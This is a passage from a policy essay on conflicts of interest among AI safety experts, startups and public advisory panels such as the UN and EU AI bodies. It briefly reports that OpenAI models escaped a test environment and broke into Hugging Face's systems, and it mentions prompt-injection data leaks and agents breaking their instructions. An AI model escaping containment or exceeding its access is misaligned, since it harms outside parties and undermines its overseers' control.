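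Other directors have ties too. The non-profit counted eight of its nine voting members as independent on its 2024 return. Not For Private Gain accepts that Altman is the only manager on the current board, but argues that most members are entangled with OpenAI's business, for example because they run companies that are large customers or hold interests in the sector. Two directors who joined in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that OpenAI's website profiles as customers. Kolter is more independent than most of the board in that he has no seat on the for-profit company's board.

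He told Shlegeris that he worked much more on manipulation by outsiders and on misuse than on loss of control, where an AI system itself does harm that nobody intended. Until recently, he said, he had thought of loss of control as hypothetical. Gray Swan's products have a similar emphasis. He also observed that companies have a clear business reason to fix prompt injection, since nobody will use an agent that sometimes leaks their data. This matches the earlier worry that safety startups study the dangers customers will pay to avoid.

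In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kolter's committee is overseeing the investigation. Christiano joined OpenAI's board soon afterwards and wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that there was now a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term.

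Christiano's arrival also weakens a practical objection to Kolter's recusal. When Kolter was the committee's only AI safety specialist, the other members would have struggled to assess a model without him. Now Christiano could lead the discussion of a Gray Swan result while Kolter stepped out. The committee still depends heavily on tests run by others, which gives it more reason to care who profits from them. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff.

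The shortage of experts is therefore a good reason to appoint Kolter, but it does not justify keeping the terms private, because publishing them would not reduce the committee's expertise.

### Virtue AI, Invariant Labs and LatticeFlow

Three other firms with academic founders sell to the same kinds of customer. Virtue AI, where Dawn Song declared a role in 2025, is the most similar to Gray Swan. It sells automated red teaming and software that blocks harmful behaviour, much like Shade and Cygnal. Its founders also include Bo Li, a computer scientist who has often written papers with Song.

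The two firms' founders have also done research together. Gray Swan's research page lists DecodingTrust, a 2023 assessment of how far users could trust GPT models, by Li, Song, Sanmi Koyejo and Hendrycks, among others. The page includes work from as early as 2018, well before Gray Swan existed, and many of the papers come from Hendrycks's time at Berkeley with Song. In a December 2025 paper, Kolter, Fredrikson, Percy Liang and others found that purpose-built AI agents could outperform 90% of the professional security testers they competed against. Liang had declared a role at Virtue AI that summer. A lab that wanted a second opinion on Gray Swan's work could easily end up asking one of its founders' co-authors, though researchers at competing companies often publish together and there is nothing improper about it.

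Invariant Labs came out of ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, and worked on the security of AI agents. Snyk, which sells tools for finding flaws in software, bought it in 2025. Like the sale of TruEra to Snowflake, the acquisition moved university research into a larger company's product within a few years.

LatticeFlow, also from ETH Zurich, is the most relevant of the three to regulation. In 2024 it worked with researchers from ETH and INSAIT, a Bulgarian institute, to release COMPL-AI, which turns the EU's AI Act into tests for language models. The Act uses broad legal terms and seldom specifies how to measure them, so someone else has to decide. For example, the Act requires robustness, which an engineer might take to mean that a model should give the same answer when a user rewords a question or makes a spelling mistake. The engineer can then ask 1,000 questions in two versions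 each and score the model by the share of answers that match, so 930 matches would give a score of 0.93.

Each step involves a choice, because the law doesn't specify whether rewording is the right test or whether 0.93 is good enough. Academics who make these choices influence what compliance means in practice, and LatticeFlow sells assessments of AI systems to companies that need to comply. This resembles what Gorrell accused Hendrycks of in 2024, except that LatticeFlow's researchers interpreted an existing law, and did so openly under the company's name.

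COMPL-AI gave developers a technical reading of the Act, which they needed. The researchers published it as free software, so competitors can use it and critics can check it. It has no legal force, since regulators and courts decide what the Act requires. The company that designed the tests could benefit indirectly if customers get used to them, because it will understand them best. It also has little reason to add a test that its own products handle badly. Because the tests are public, outsiders can look for such gaps, which they couldn't do with a private audit method.

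### The audit market in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It is due to create the kind of market for legally required audits that critics predicted in 2024, though in a different state.

Gray Swan said in 2024 that it was not a compliance auditing company and would not become one. The products in its 2026 announcement are for attacking, monitoring and protecting AI systems, and none is an audit. The company probably gives up little by keeping its promise, because auditing is hard to combine with selling these products. An auditor has to be independent of the developer, so a firm that the developer has paid all year for testing would be an odd choice. US law similarly bars audit firms from selling many consulting services to the listed companies whose accounts they check.

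Virtue AI would face the same difficulty if it sold its tools to a developer it wanted to audit, though it doesn't appear to have made a promise like Gray Swan's. LatticeFlow has the most relevant experience, since it already compares AI systems with legal requirements, but it would have to do this for a different law. Invariant Labs is now part of a company that sells security tools, so it is more likely to supply evidence for an audit than to sign one. Accounting firms and non-profits such as METR could also compete for the work.

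The auditing market may not be large. If ten developers each paid $1 million a year (both figures are guesses), the auditors would share $10 million, a quarter of what Gray Swan raised in one round.

Gray Swan used regulation as a selling point in its 2026 announcement. Link writes that "with global regulatory frameworks tightening", the costs of deploying unsecured AI are rising quickly. In 2024 the company had described its business model as independent of SB 1047. The statements are compatible, because the earlier one concerned a single Californian bill, while Link was writing about rules worldwide and mainly addressing businesses that use AI. But a company that tells customers that stricter rules make its products more valuable can no longer claim to be indifferent to regulation in general, and a founder who advises a legislature on such rules has an interest to declare.

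Gorrell was right that developers would want tools like Shade. But they bought them after Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and years before the first audit is due in Illinois, which supports Gray Swan's claim that it did not need the bill. Regulation may still have helped, because SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety protocols since the start of 2026, which gives them more reason to pay for tests they can cite.

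From 2028, a developer that has used Shade all year could give the records to whichever auditor it hires. Gray Swan would then earn money from a compulsory audit without conducting it, as Gorrell predicted, and would not break its promise.

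## 2022 to 2026: advising without equity, and other ways to limit a stake

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, worked on AI safety at OpenAI for two years and says the company never offered him shares. Hendrycks agreed to advise two AI companies for a combined $13 a year. The complaint about Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan was that he would get richer if the company's value rose. Neither man stood to gain that way from these roles, though both still had reasons to stay on good terms with the companies.

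### Aaronson's leave at OpenAI

Aaronson's field is quantum computing and complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. He announced in *OpenAI!*, a June 2022 blog post, that he was taking a year's leave to look for theoretical foundations for AI safety. In a lecture that November, Aaronson (2022) said he had worked on AI safety for only five months, mostly from Austin. The podcast AXRP (2023) described the visit as lasting a year, but he stayed for two.

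He described his terms in *In Support of SB 1047*, a post he wrote after the leave, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill. He wrote that, unlike with some former employees, OpenAI had never offered him equity or asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company), so it had no power over him as long as he kept its secrets. He then backed the bill, which OpenAI opposed.

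Shares can give a company power over former employees. Suppose a former employee holds $2 million of stock in a private company and can sell it only in sales the company organises. If the company also decides who may take part, the former employee has a strong reason not to annoy it. Aaronson had no shares, but he also had a professorship to return to, which probably did as much for his independence. His support for the bill is therefore only weak evidence that the terms of his leave made him more independent.

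Aaronson still had some ties to OpenAI. He called himself "incredibly grateful" to the company, and gratitude can be an interest under Davis and Stark's definition. In the 2022 lecture he said he could not discuss certain topics, including the capabilities of the newest systems. A critic with no access to the company could have speculated about them freely, but would have known much less. Aaronson does not say in his post what OpenAI paid him.

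### Hendrycks at xAI and Scale AI

Hendrycks began advising xAI when Elon Musk founded it in 2023. He told TIME that he held no equity and took a $1 annual salary to avoid conflicts of interest. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government website, listed the same terms in April 2025. From November 2024, he also received $12 a year from Scale AI, which labels data for companies that train models.

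A person can work for $1 a year only if they have other money. Hendrycks still ran CAIS, and VentureBeat reported when he joined xAI that over 90% of the charity's funding came through Open Philanthropy. Nominal pay therefore suits professors, heads of non-profits and the wealthy, but not junior researchers without a second income. Anyone judging the independence of people on such terms needs to know where their other income comes from.

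Hendrycks's advisory roles benefited the companies beyond the inexpensive advice he gave. VentureBeat's headline presented xAI as a top lab focused on an AI apocalypse. In an online discussion among people worried about AI risk, someone asked why anyone should consider xAI safety-conscious, and one answer was that Hendrycks advised it. Scale AI, then valued at $14 billion, gained an adviser with contacts across the industry. Goldman added that he might strengthen its ties to the incoming Trump administration because he was close to Musk.

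Hendrycks said he joined xAI to have influence. He told TIME that he considered competitive pressure the largest risk factor and had raised it with Musk at their first meeting. He expected xAI to become a leading company with or without him, and preferred to be there advising it on making its systems safe. This is a reasonable argument for taking the job, but it also gives an adviser a reason to stay when the company behaves badly, since he loses his influence if he leaves.

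In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company appeared to be breaking with industry standards. Hendrycks, an xAI adviser who held no shares in the company, publicly disputed one of the critics' claims. He may well have been right, because an adviser can know about tests that outsiders haven't seen. But without a published report, outsiders could not check his answer and had to decide how far to trust someone who worked with the company.

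### Stuart Russell's fee in Musk v. OpenAI

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, testified for Musk in May 2026 in the lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit into a business. His pay, which came out in court, is the best-documented payment to an academic safety researcher in a dispute between AI companies. Musk's lawyers paid him $5,000 an hour, according to an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reported that Russell disclosed a total of roughly $250,000, or about 20% of his annual earnings.

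*Stuart Russell Testifies for Elon Musk at $5,000/Hour*, published in The CSR Journal, a less established outlet, reports that the rate falls to $1,500 after the first 40 hours, that the total is about $235,000, and that the money comes through Musk's family office. Those terms would mean about 63 hours of work, 40 for $200,000 and 23 for the other $35,000. Wang's figure would mean 50 hours at a flat $5,000 an hour.

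Musk's expert on non-profit governance, whom Local News Matters names as David Schizer, also charged $1,500 an hour. He told the court that this was his normal consulting rate and that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). That comes to 200 to 250 hours. Russell's opening rate was more than three times as high, but he earned less in total.

OpenAI had tried to exclude Russell's evidence as unreliable. The judge refused most of the request but barred him from discussing catastrophe or extinction, because the case was about a charity's obligations and not AI safety, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Russell testified that the potential profits could push companies to race and to treat safety as "a secondary consideration." On cross-examination, a lawyer asked whether the same incentives would apply to Musk, who was paying Russell, if Tesla was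 building human-level AI. Russell said he did not know whether it was, but that if so, they would, Local News Matters reported.

The jury rejected Musk's case later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Russell had been warning about AI for years before the trial, so Musk's lawyers probably chose him for his views, and there is little reason to think the fee produced them. But Musk also owned a competitor of OpenAI. If Russell later compared the two companies' safety records, readers would have good reason to want to know that the owner of one had recently provided a fifth of Russell's income.

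US federal courts generally require a paid expert's written report to state the compensation, and the other side's lawyers can ask about it in front of the jury. Scientific journals ask for much less detail. Gillian Hadfield and Jeff Clune declared advisory roles at OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the 2024 *Science* article, but the declarations gave no amounts. OpenAI's tax return disclosed Kolter's pay as a director because US non-profits have to report such payments.

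### Should people who judge risk receive cash instead of shares?

In 2024, safety researchers debated online whether labs should stop giving shares to the employees who evaluate how dangerous models are. Nearly all lab staff receive much of their pay in equity, which would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. An evaluator who reports that a model is dangerous could therefore lose a lot of money. Supporters wanted labs to pay evaluators in cash instead.

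One participant estimated that the large labs paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. An evaluator who earned $850,000 on those terms and had collected four years of shares would hold about $2.27 million in stock if the share price had not changed. If her warning delayed a model and the company's value fell by 5%, she would lose about $113,000 that she would have kept if all her pay had been in cash.

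She might still lose her job. If the warning creates a 10% risk of dismissal and she would need six months to find equally well-paid work, her expected loss from dismissal is $42,500 whether the lab pays her in shares or cash. On these invented numbers, paying her in cash removes nearly three-quarters of the financial pressure to stay silent. It would remove less at a company that readily dismisses critics, and more for an early employee whose shares had risen tenfold.

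Owning shares can give an evaluator a good reason to catch problems before a release, since a chatbot that leaks customers' data, for example, can hurt the share price. The incentive is much worse for disasters that mostly harm other people, which safety evaluators are supposed to catch. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, while the damage to the public could be far larger.

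Cost is a weak objection to the change, because few employees evaluate risk. Opponents said that labs might not have the cash. Replacing the equity of a thousand employees would cost roughly $600 million a year, and OpenAI was reportedly losing $5 billion a year at the time. But for 50 evaluators on the terms above, the lab would need about $28 million a year. Daily Bruin's *UCLA’s AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026), a student newspaper column citing Bloomberg, puts OpenAI's projected revenue for 2026 at $50 billion, of which $28 million is less than 0.06%. A lab short of cash could also sell investors the shares it would have given evaluators and pay salaries with the proceeds.

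Recruitment is a more serious problem. Shares in a fast-growing lab can multiply in value, unlike a salary. A strong researcher who cares about both safety and money might choose to work on making models more capable, where the pay still included shares. The lab could offer evaluators extra cash, but it would have to guess how much the shares would have gained. Paying evaluators differently might also set them apart from their colleagues, who could then take their warnings less seriously.

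Some defenders of equity argued, correctly, that a warning is more convincing when the person giving it stands to lose money. But equity also makes reassurance less convincing, because an evaluator with shares gains if the model goes on sale. Labs publish system cards for models they have already decided to release, so most of what the public reads from evaluators is reassurance, which would be more credible if the evaluators were paid in cash instead.

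The salary is still an incentive, and an evaluator with a mortgage may fear losing her salary more than a fall in the share price. One participant suggested paying evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then giving them a large prize. Only people with other income could take such a job, and the prize would reward them for predicting disasters that a good evaluator should help prevent.

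The proposal's main limitation is that executives usually make the final decision, and they own far more equity than evaluators. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in the Musk trial that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, as Wang reported. A 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost him nearly $300 million. Changing the pay of 50 evaluators would make their advice more trustworthy but wouldn't change his incentives.

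Paying in cash instead of equity would change little for a professor who tests models as a consultant, since labs commonly pay consultants in cash already. It would matter more for advisers to startups, if the startups could afford it. Cash could not replace a founder's shares, because they are not a wage.

### Pledges, recusal and divestment

People who already have a stake can promise to give it away. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder. While he was considering work on AI safety standards, he said publicly that she had pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity, but that the pledge was not legally binding and did not cover her OpenAI equity. He planned to disclose the conflict at the start of meetings, and said he might limit himself to giving advice or even leave the field.

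If a family donates 80% of a stake that has gained $10 million, it keeps $2 million of the gain. For a founder's family, the remaining fifth can still be a fortune. The pledged shares also give donors a reason to want the company to succeed, because the money would go to causes they care about, such as malaria treatment or AI safety research. They may find this unselfish reason easier to act on than greed. Some safety staff at labs give future donations as a reason for accepting equity.

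Someone who recuses themselves keeps their interests but takes no part in certain decisions. Christiano's recusal at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), his government employer, is unusually broad because it covers every model evaluation as well as matters involving OpenAI. This breadth makes sense because a harsh evaluation of Anthropic could help OpenAI.

It also means CAISI has lost Christiano for the work he knows best. The OpenAI Foundation describes his earlier work at the centre as evaluating frontier models, including capabilities that matter for national security. It is unclear from the one-sentence note how CAISI would treat general advice on how every developer should test its models, which would affect OpenAI without being about OpenAI or evaluating a particular model. It is also unclear from the announcement whether Christiano kept any financial interest from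 his years as an OpenAI employee, 2017 to 2021.

Divesting shares, as Hendrycks chose to do with his Gray Swan shares, ends the owner's financial interest in their future price. An adviser who accepts only nominal pay never acquires a financial stake.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | How outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal pay, no equity | Income from the company and any gain from its growth | Dependence on whoever pays the person's living costs | Mostly by trusting the person's statement |
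| Pledge to donate | Personal gain from the pledged shares, if the owner keeps the promise | Gain from the other shares, and a wish to have more to give | Only after the donation, if someone publishes it |
| Recusal | The person's part in specified decisions | The stake itself, and influence on general rules | By reading the terms and minutes, if they are public |
| Divestment | Gain or loss from later changes in the share price | Any sale proceeds, and decisions made before the sale | By asking the company to confirm the transfer |

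Divestment and refusing equity are the most reliable ways to limit a financial conflict of interest, because they do not depend on the person behaving well later. A pledge to donate shares is the weakest of the four methods until the owner hands them over. An irrevocable transfer to a charity the owner doesn't control would be much stronger, and would amount to divestment. Recusal works well for a committee member who has a conflict over one supplier, provided somebody else on the committee understands the subject. It works badly for a chief executive, who would have to stay out of most of the job.

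### The interests that survive

A researcher who has given up all financial interest in a lab may still want access to its unreleased models, staff and data. Early access can give an academic a paper that nobody else could write, and it offers someone like Hendrycks or Christiano a chance to prevent a disaster. Christiano estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and he joined OpenAI's board because he thought the company could significantly reduce that risk. Someone who believes this has a far better reason than money to avoid being pushed out. They might, perhaps rightly, accept a weak safeguard today to keep a vote on a more important one next year.

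Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, which is good advice for anyone inclined to trust a company because a respected researcher has joined it.

A researcher's reputation can also create opposing pressures, which selling shares does not affect. Researchers who have publicly defended a decision to work with a lab will find it embarrassing to conclude that the lab used them for publicity. But safety researchers who appear too friendly to industry may lose the respect of colleagues.

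Friendship is hard to avoid in such a small field. Aaronson joined OpenAI to work with Jan Leike, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever. Most of the people he worked with on its former Superalignment team, a safety group, left while he was there. Christiano, who now helps oversee the company, was once Aaronson's student. A rule against judging friends' work would leave few experts eligible, though a committee can at least ask someone who isn't a friend for a second opinion.

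Disclosure forms may be worst at capturing the prospect of future employment. Aaronson's one-year visit became two, and Christiano returned to OpenAI as a director five years after leaving its staff. Neither case suggests that the prospect of more work influenced what they said in the meantime. But labs pay far more than universities, and a professor who might want a job at one in three years has a reason to soften any criticism of it now. The Department of Energy treats a job application as a potential conflict of interest, but a researcher who only hopes for an offer has nothing to report.

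## 2023 to 2026: what public bodies ask their AI experts to disclose

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, and press reports said he would give up AI holdings to take the job. A government can ask for this because it chooses whom to appoint. A public body can also ask its experts about everything they own, publish the answers and reject anyone who refuses, whereas university officials check financial interests only against funded research. The governments that have set up AI bodies since 2023 have used this power very unevenly.

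Selling shares also does less to remove a conflict of interest for an investor than for a professor with one startup. Investors often hold stakes through a fund they manage with partners. They can sell their personal shares, but they can't sell the fund's shares on their own, and they usually have a right to part of its profits. If a partner is due 5% of a fund's profits and the fund gains $40 million on an AI company, the partner gets $2 million without personally owning shares in it. An announcement that an investor has sold AI holdings is therefore of limited use without a list of what they sold and kept.

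### The UK taskforce and the International AI Safety Report

The taskforce's other members soon attracted questions too. In Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), the campaign group The Citizens alleged, based on the members' backgrounds, that private interests might unduly influence the taskforce. Backgrounds can show that a member has an interest, but not what effect it had.

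In a report that October, The Citizens (2023) said it was unclear whether Paul Christiano, one of the taskforce's advisers, still had a financial interest in OpenAI. The group added that he had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million. Only the first point concerns Christiano's own money, since the grant would not have made him any richer. One line in a public declaration in 2023 could have settled whether he had a financial interest, but the announcement almost three years later that he was joining OpenAI's board left the question open again.

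The UK government also wrote the first rules for the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on advanced AI that Yoshua Bengio chairs. One principle in the government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) is that reports should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". The rules don't include a declaration form, assign anyone to read declarations, or specify what happens if a contributor has a conflict of interest.

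The report's procedures are much more detailed about disagreements than about conflicts of interest. An advisory panel of representatives nominated by the countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit, plus one from the United Nations, comments on drafts. If the panel can't agree, the chair decides, and members who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. The chair also has the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording. The procedures give no process for a reader who suspects that a writer has a stake in the subject.

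The contributors' names were public and the report could not recommend policies, which limits the harm a contributor's private interests could do. But summarising research takes judgement. A writer with shares in a safety-tool company might give more space to studies in which models were easy to break, and sincerely think those studies were the best. These rules covered only the first report, in its two 2024 versions, and the government planned to review them before any later edition.

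### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's scientific panel of independent experts has more direct power over companies. Its members advise on which general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk", according to a call for applicants by the European Commission (2025). Developers of those models have extra duties under the EU's AI Act, including testing them for dangerous weaknesses, so a member's advice could raise or lower a particular company's costs.

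This helps explain why the EU panel's rules are stricter than those of the other AI bodies described here. The European Commission wrote in the panel's founding regulation that the experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes that independence a condition of selection. It also requires each expert to draw up a public declaration of interests and makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for preventing and managing conflicts.

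"Provider" covers anyone who develops an AI system and puts it on the market, including small startups as well as frontier labs. A founder of Gray Swan or Virtue AI would probably be ineligible, because both sell protective software that itself uses AI. The founder of a firm that only audited other companies' models might be eligible, although that firm could gain customers whenever the panel advised that a model posed systemic risk. Outsiders could see the audit firm on the founder's public declaration and judge the advice accordingly.

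The European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) gives members some say over how the principles work in practice. They adopt their rules of procedure by simple majority, but only on a proposal from the secretariat and with its agreement, and must review the rules at least every two years.

Excluding everyone with ties to a provider makes a panel of up to 60 experts harder to fill. The Commission can still consult company researchers in other ways, and arguably it should hear them as company researchers rather than as panel members.

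### What the UN resolution requires

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members summarise research for all member states on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They can't recommend policies, and unlike the EU's experts, they don't advise on individual models.

Diplomats changed the clause on conflicts of interest several times during the negotiations. The first draft required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they were nominated, which the International Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business group, welcomed. A later draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), only encouraged disclosure, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts and also applied while members served on the panel. By late June,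 a new draft (United Nations, 2025) had made disclosure compulsory again and dropped the three adjectives.

The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), keeps the requirement. Candidates must fully disclose "all conflicts of interest" when nominated, and members must keep doing so after appointment. Conflicts can include financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality.

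Without the word "perceived", a member could reasonably leave out an apparent conflict, such as an old advisory role at a company whose shares they have since given away. A bigger weakness is that the resolution covers conflicts, whereas the first draft covered interests, so members have to decide whether their shares amount to a conflict before they declare them. The US rule for health research is safer because it leaves that decision to an official.

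In its *FAQ* on the panel, the United Nations describes the duty more broadly, saying that members must disclose every interest that "could create a conflict of interest". Under this version, a member would report the shares even if they were sure the shares made no difference.

The resolution doesn't specify who reads the declarations, whether the public can see them, or what happens when a member has a conflict. It does call for voluntary contributions that are "made public in the interest of full transparency". That phrase was missing from the draft that only encouraged disclosure, so the diplomats evidently considered publication but applied it only to donations.

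Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the gaps exist because governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and so adopted a vague resolution. The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write its procedures and then administer them. At the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, by contrast, a plenary of all member states decides the conflict-of-interest policy.

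The AI panel's leaders are therefore writing rules that will apply to themselves and their colleagues. This is awkward, but it keeps the conflict rules out of the control of governments, which could use them to remove scientists whose findings they disliked. Oweke reports that rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, while almost everyone agreed on protecting the panel from large technology companies.

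Members also have the legal status of UN experts on mission. They have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and UN conduct regulations from 2002 apply to them. The promise helps against requests from government ministers, but it does much less about shares, because a shareholder doesn't need instructions to know which findings would hurt the company. Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless told the panel, in remarks published by the United Nations, that its independence was "grounded in conflict-of-interest safeguards".

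### Who sits on the UN panel

Over 2,600 people applied, and the General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026. The members then elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. The posts are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, so members need income from elsewhere.

Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large US technology firms. The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* match this count, listing one member each from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. In all, eleven biographies name a technology business or a bank that the member works for, runs or helped to found. Five of these eleven members also hold academic posts. They work on many parts of AI, and not all are safety researchers.

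| Member | Academic post | Company role in the UN biography |
|---|---|---|
| Silvio Savarese | Professor at Stanford | Chief scientist of Salesforce |
| Román Orús | Professor at DIPC, a Spanish physics centre | Co-founder and chief science officer of Multiverse Computing |
| Piotr Sankowski | Professor at the University of Warsaw | Co-founder of MIM Solutions |
| Vukosi Marivate | Professor at the University of Pretoria | Co-founder of Lelapa AI |
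| Tuka Alhanai | Research leader at New York University Abu Dhabi | Founding partner of Ghamut |

These biographies give more than California published in 2025, when its working group listed contributors without their company roles. But they are meant to show that the members are qualified. They include no shareholdings, research grants or consulting fees, and one mentions "multiple boards" without naming any. Readers can't tell whether a co-founder still owns half of the company or sold everything years ago.

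A public job title can prompt objections before an appointment, when they are most useful. Ukraine abstained when the General Assembly voted on the panel's members, and its representative spoke of a potential conflict of interest over the expert nominated by Russia, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The representative said that this person's many links to Russian institutions included managing a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly still appointed the nominee, Andrei Neznamov, who is the only Russian member. His UN biography lists him as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, which is a senior job but not the job of running the bank.

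The UN could have avoided many of these cases by excluding people with such ties. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended an expert committee with no direct ties to industry or government. Each of the committee's working groups could have included up to three specialists with industry ties, so company researchers could have supplied technical knowledge without sitting on the main committee.

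Excluding founders would have been harder for the UN than for the EU, because the UN panel has to represent every region and countries at very different levels of technological development. In a country with few AI researchers, the best-known professor may well have founded the best-known startup. A ban could therefore exclude a smaller country's strongest candidate, while California would lose only a handful of its many candidates. This is a good reason to allow founders on the panel, but it also makes it more important to tell readers what those founders own.

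### The July report and its critics at Umeå

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) was finished about three months after the panel first met in March 2026. Its short passage on independence covers the members' status as experts on mission and their promise about instructions, but the report contains no declarations of individual interests. The last page names the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder, as donors of money and help in kind. It doesn't give the amounts. The resolution called for contributions to be public, and it is debatable whether naming the donors is enough.

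Within days, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They asked for comprehensive declarations from every member, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and rules on recusal. They also wanted the panel to balance its teams of authors and to publish the amount and conditions of each donation. They wrote that the missing information was "not evidence of capture", meaning control by an outside interest, but complained that readers had no way to check for it.

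Tucker and colleagues also raised panel members' research agendas, an interest that would not appear in a list of shares. The report gives a lot of space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and much less to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They pointed out that this emphasis matches the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They did not doubt these members' integrity, but they asked the panel to explain how it had chosen and ranked its topics.

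People who study catastrophic risk or inequality were always likely to find their subject important, and declarations can't do much about this. Publishing why the topics were chosen and where members disagreed would help more. The report instead presents a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full.

Another objection was that the panel relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, after warning about developers testing their own models. The panel may have had little choice, since developers have far better access to the newest models than anyone else. It could still have told readers which figures came from a company that stood to gain from them.

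The report's content shows little sign that the members from technology companies controlled it. The panel warned that a few firms hold too much of the world's AI capability, that reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that AI agents sometimes break their instructions. Google, Meta and Microsoft are unlikely to have asked for these warnings. This is weak evidence, though, because readers can't see what the panel discussed and left out.

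The group called it unclear whether governments could filter the AI panel's findings, the way they approve the climate panel's summaries line by line. The UN's FAQ had already partly addressed this concern by stating that the AI panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. According to a note in the report, the people who helped with editing and drafting answered to the panel on content.

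The critics also disclosed their own interests. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and their lab has grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation. The critics' publisher, Tech Policy Press, added that it had received money from the Omidyar Network, which also funded the panel. None of these disclosures included an amount. The critics were asking the panel for more detail than they had given about themselves, which is fair in an opinion article because they were not appointed to advise 193 governments.

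### The Byline Times report of September

In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Byline Times, September 25, 2026), Ahmed reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it had assessed, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged conflicts after the newspaper's investigation.

The headline quotes only one of the UN's words, "conflicts", which is ambiguous by itself. The resolution requires members to disclose all their conflicts of interest, so UN officials would have to use that word for anything a member had properly declared. An acknowledgement of conflicts could mean that the members had followed the rule, that they had left something out, or that nobody had dealt with what they declared. The public could have told which in July if the declarations had been available.

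A tie to a donor also differs from a stake in a company. In the simplest case, a foundation holds shares in a lab and gives grants to a panel member's research institute. The member holds no shares in the lab, though the grants may pay part of the member's salary.

Suppose the foundation has $1 billion, including $200 million in the lab's shares. It gives away 5% of its assets each year, or $50 million, and $1 million of this goes to the institute. If a critical UN report cut the lab's value by 10%, the foundation would lose $20 million, which is 2% of its assets. If it then reduced every grant by 2%, the institute would lose $20,000. A member who personally owned $1 million of the lab's shares would lose $100,000. (All of these figures are invented.)

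The institute could lose the entire $1 million if the foundation disliked the member's conclusions. So a grant gives the member much more reason to please the donor than to protect the lab's share price, and these motives can conflict. For example, someone who made money from an AI company may now fund research on AI's dangers and may welcome an alarming report. To judge such a tie, a reader would need to know which conclusions the donor would welcome, in addition to the donor's financial holdings.

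"Financed" can also refer to either a grant or an investment. The $30 million from Open Philanthropy that The Citizens mentioned was a grant to OpenAI. A shareholder gains when the company's value rises, while a charity that makes a grant normally doesn't. A useful declaration would therefore list the member's own shares and fees separately from grants to the member's institute. For a large grant, it would also name any AI company in which the donor is known to have invested.

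Most academics would have some grants to list. If everyone with a link to a technology fortune had to leave the panel, it would lose many of its computer scientists, and the Umeå lab and its publisher would face questions too. Personal stakes are rarer and easier to give up, so stricter rules for them are reasonable.

### Three models from medicine and climate science

Tucker and colleagues compared the panel with three older bodies. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. The UN's climate panel collects confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews. Tucker and colleagues preferred the medicines agency's approach but wanted to add a committee and recusal rules.

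| Body | What experts declare | Who reviews it | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (2024 rules) | No set form, only a principle of transparency | Nobody named | The principle implies that readers should learn of interests |
| EU scientific panel on AI | A declaration of interests | The AI Office | Yes |
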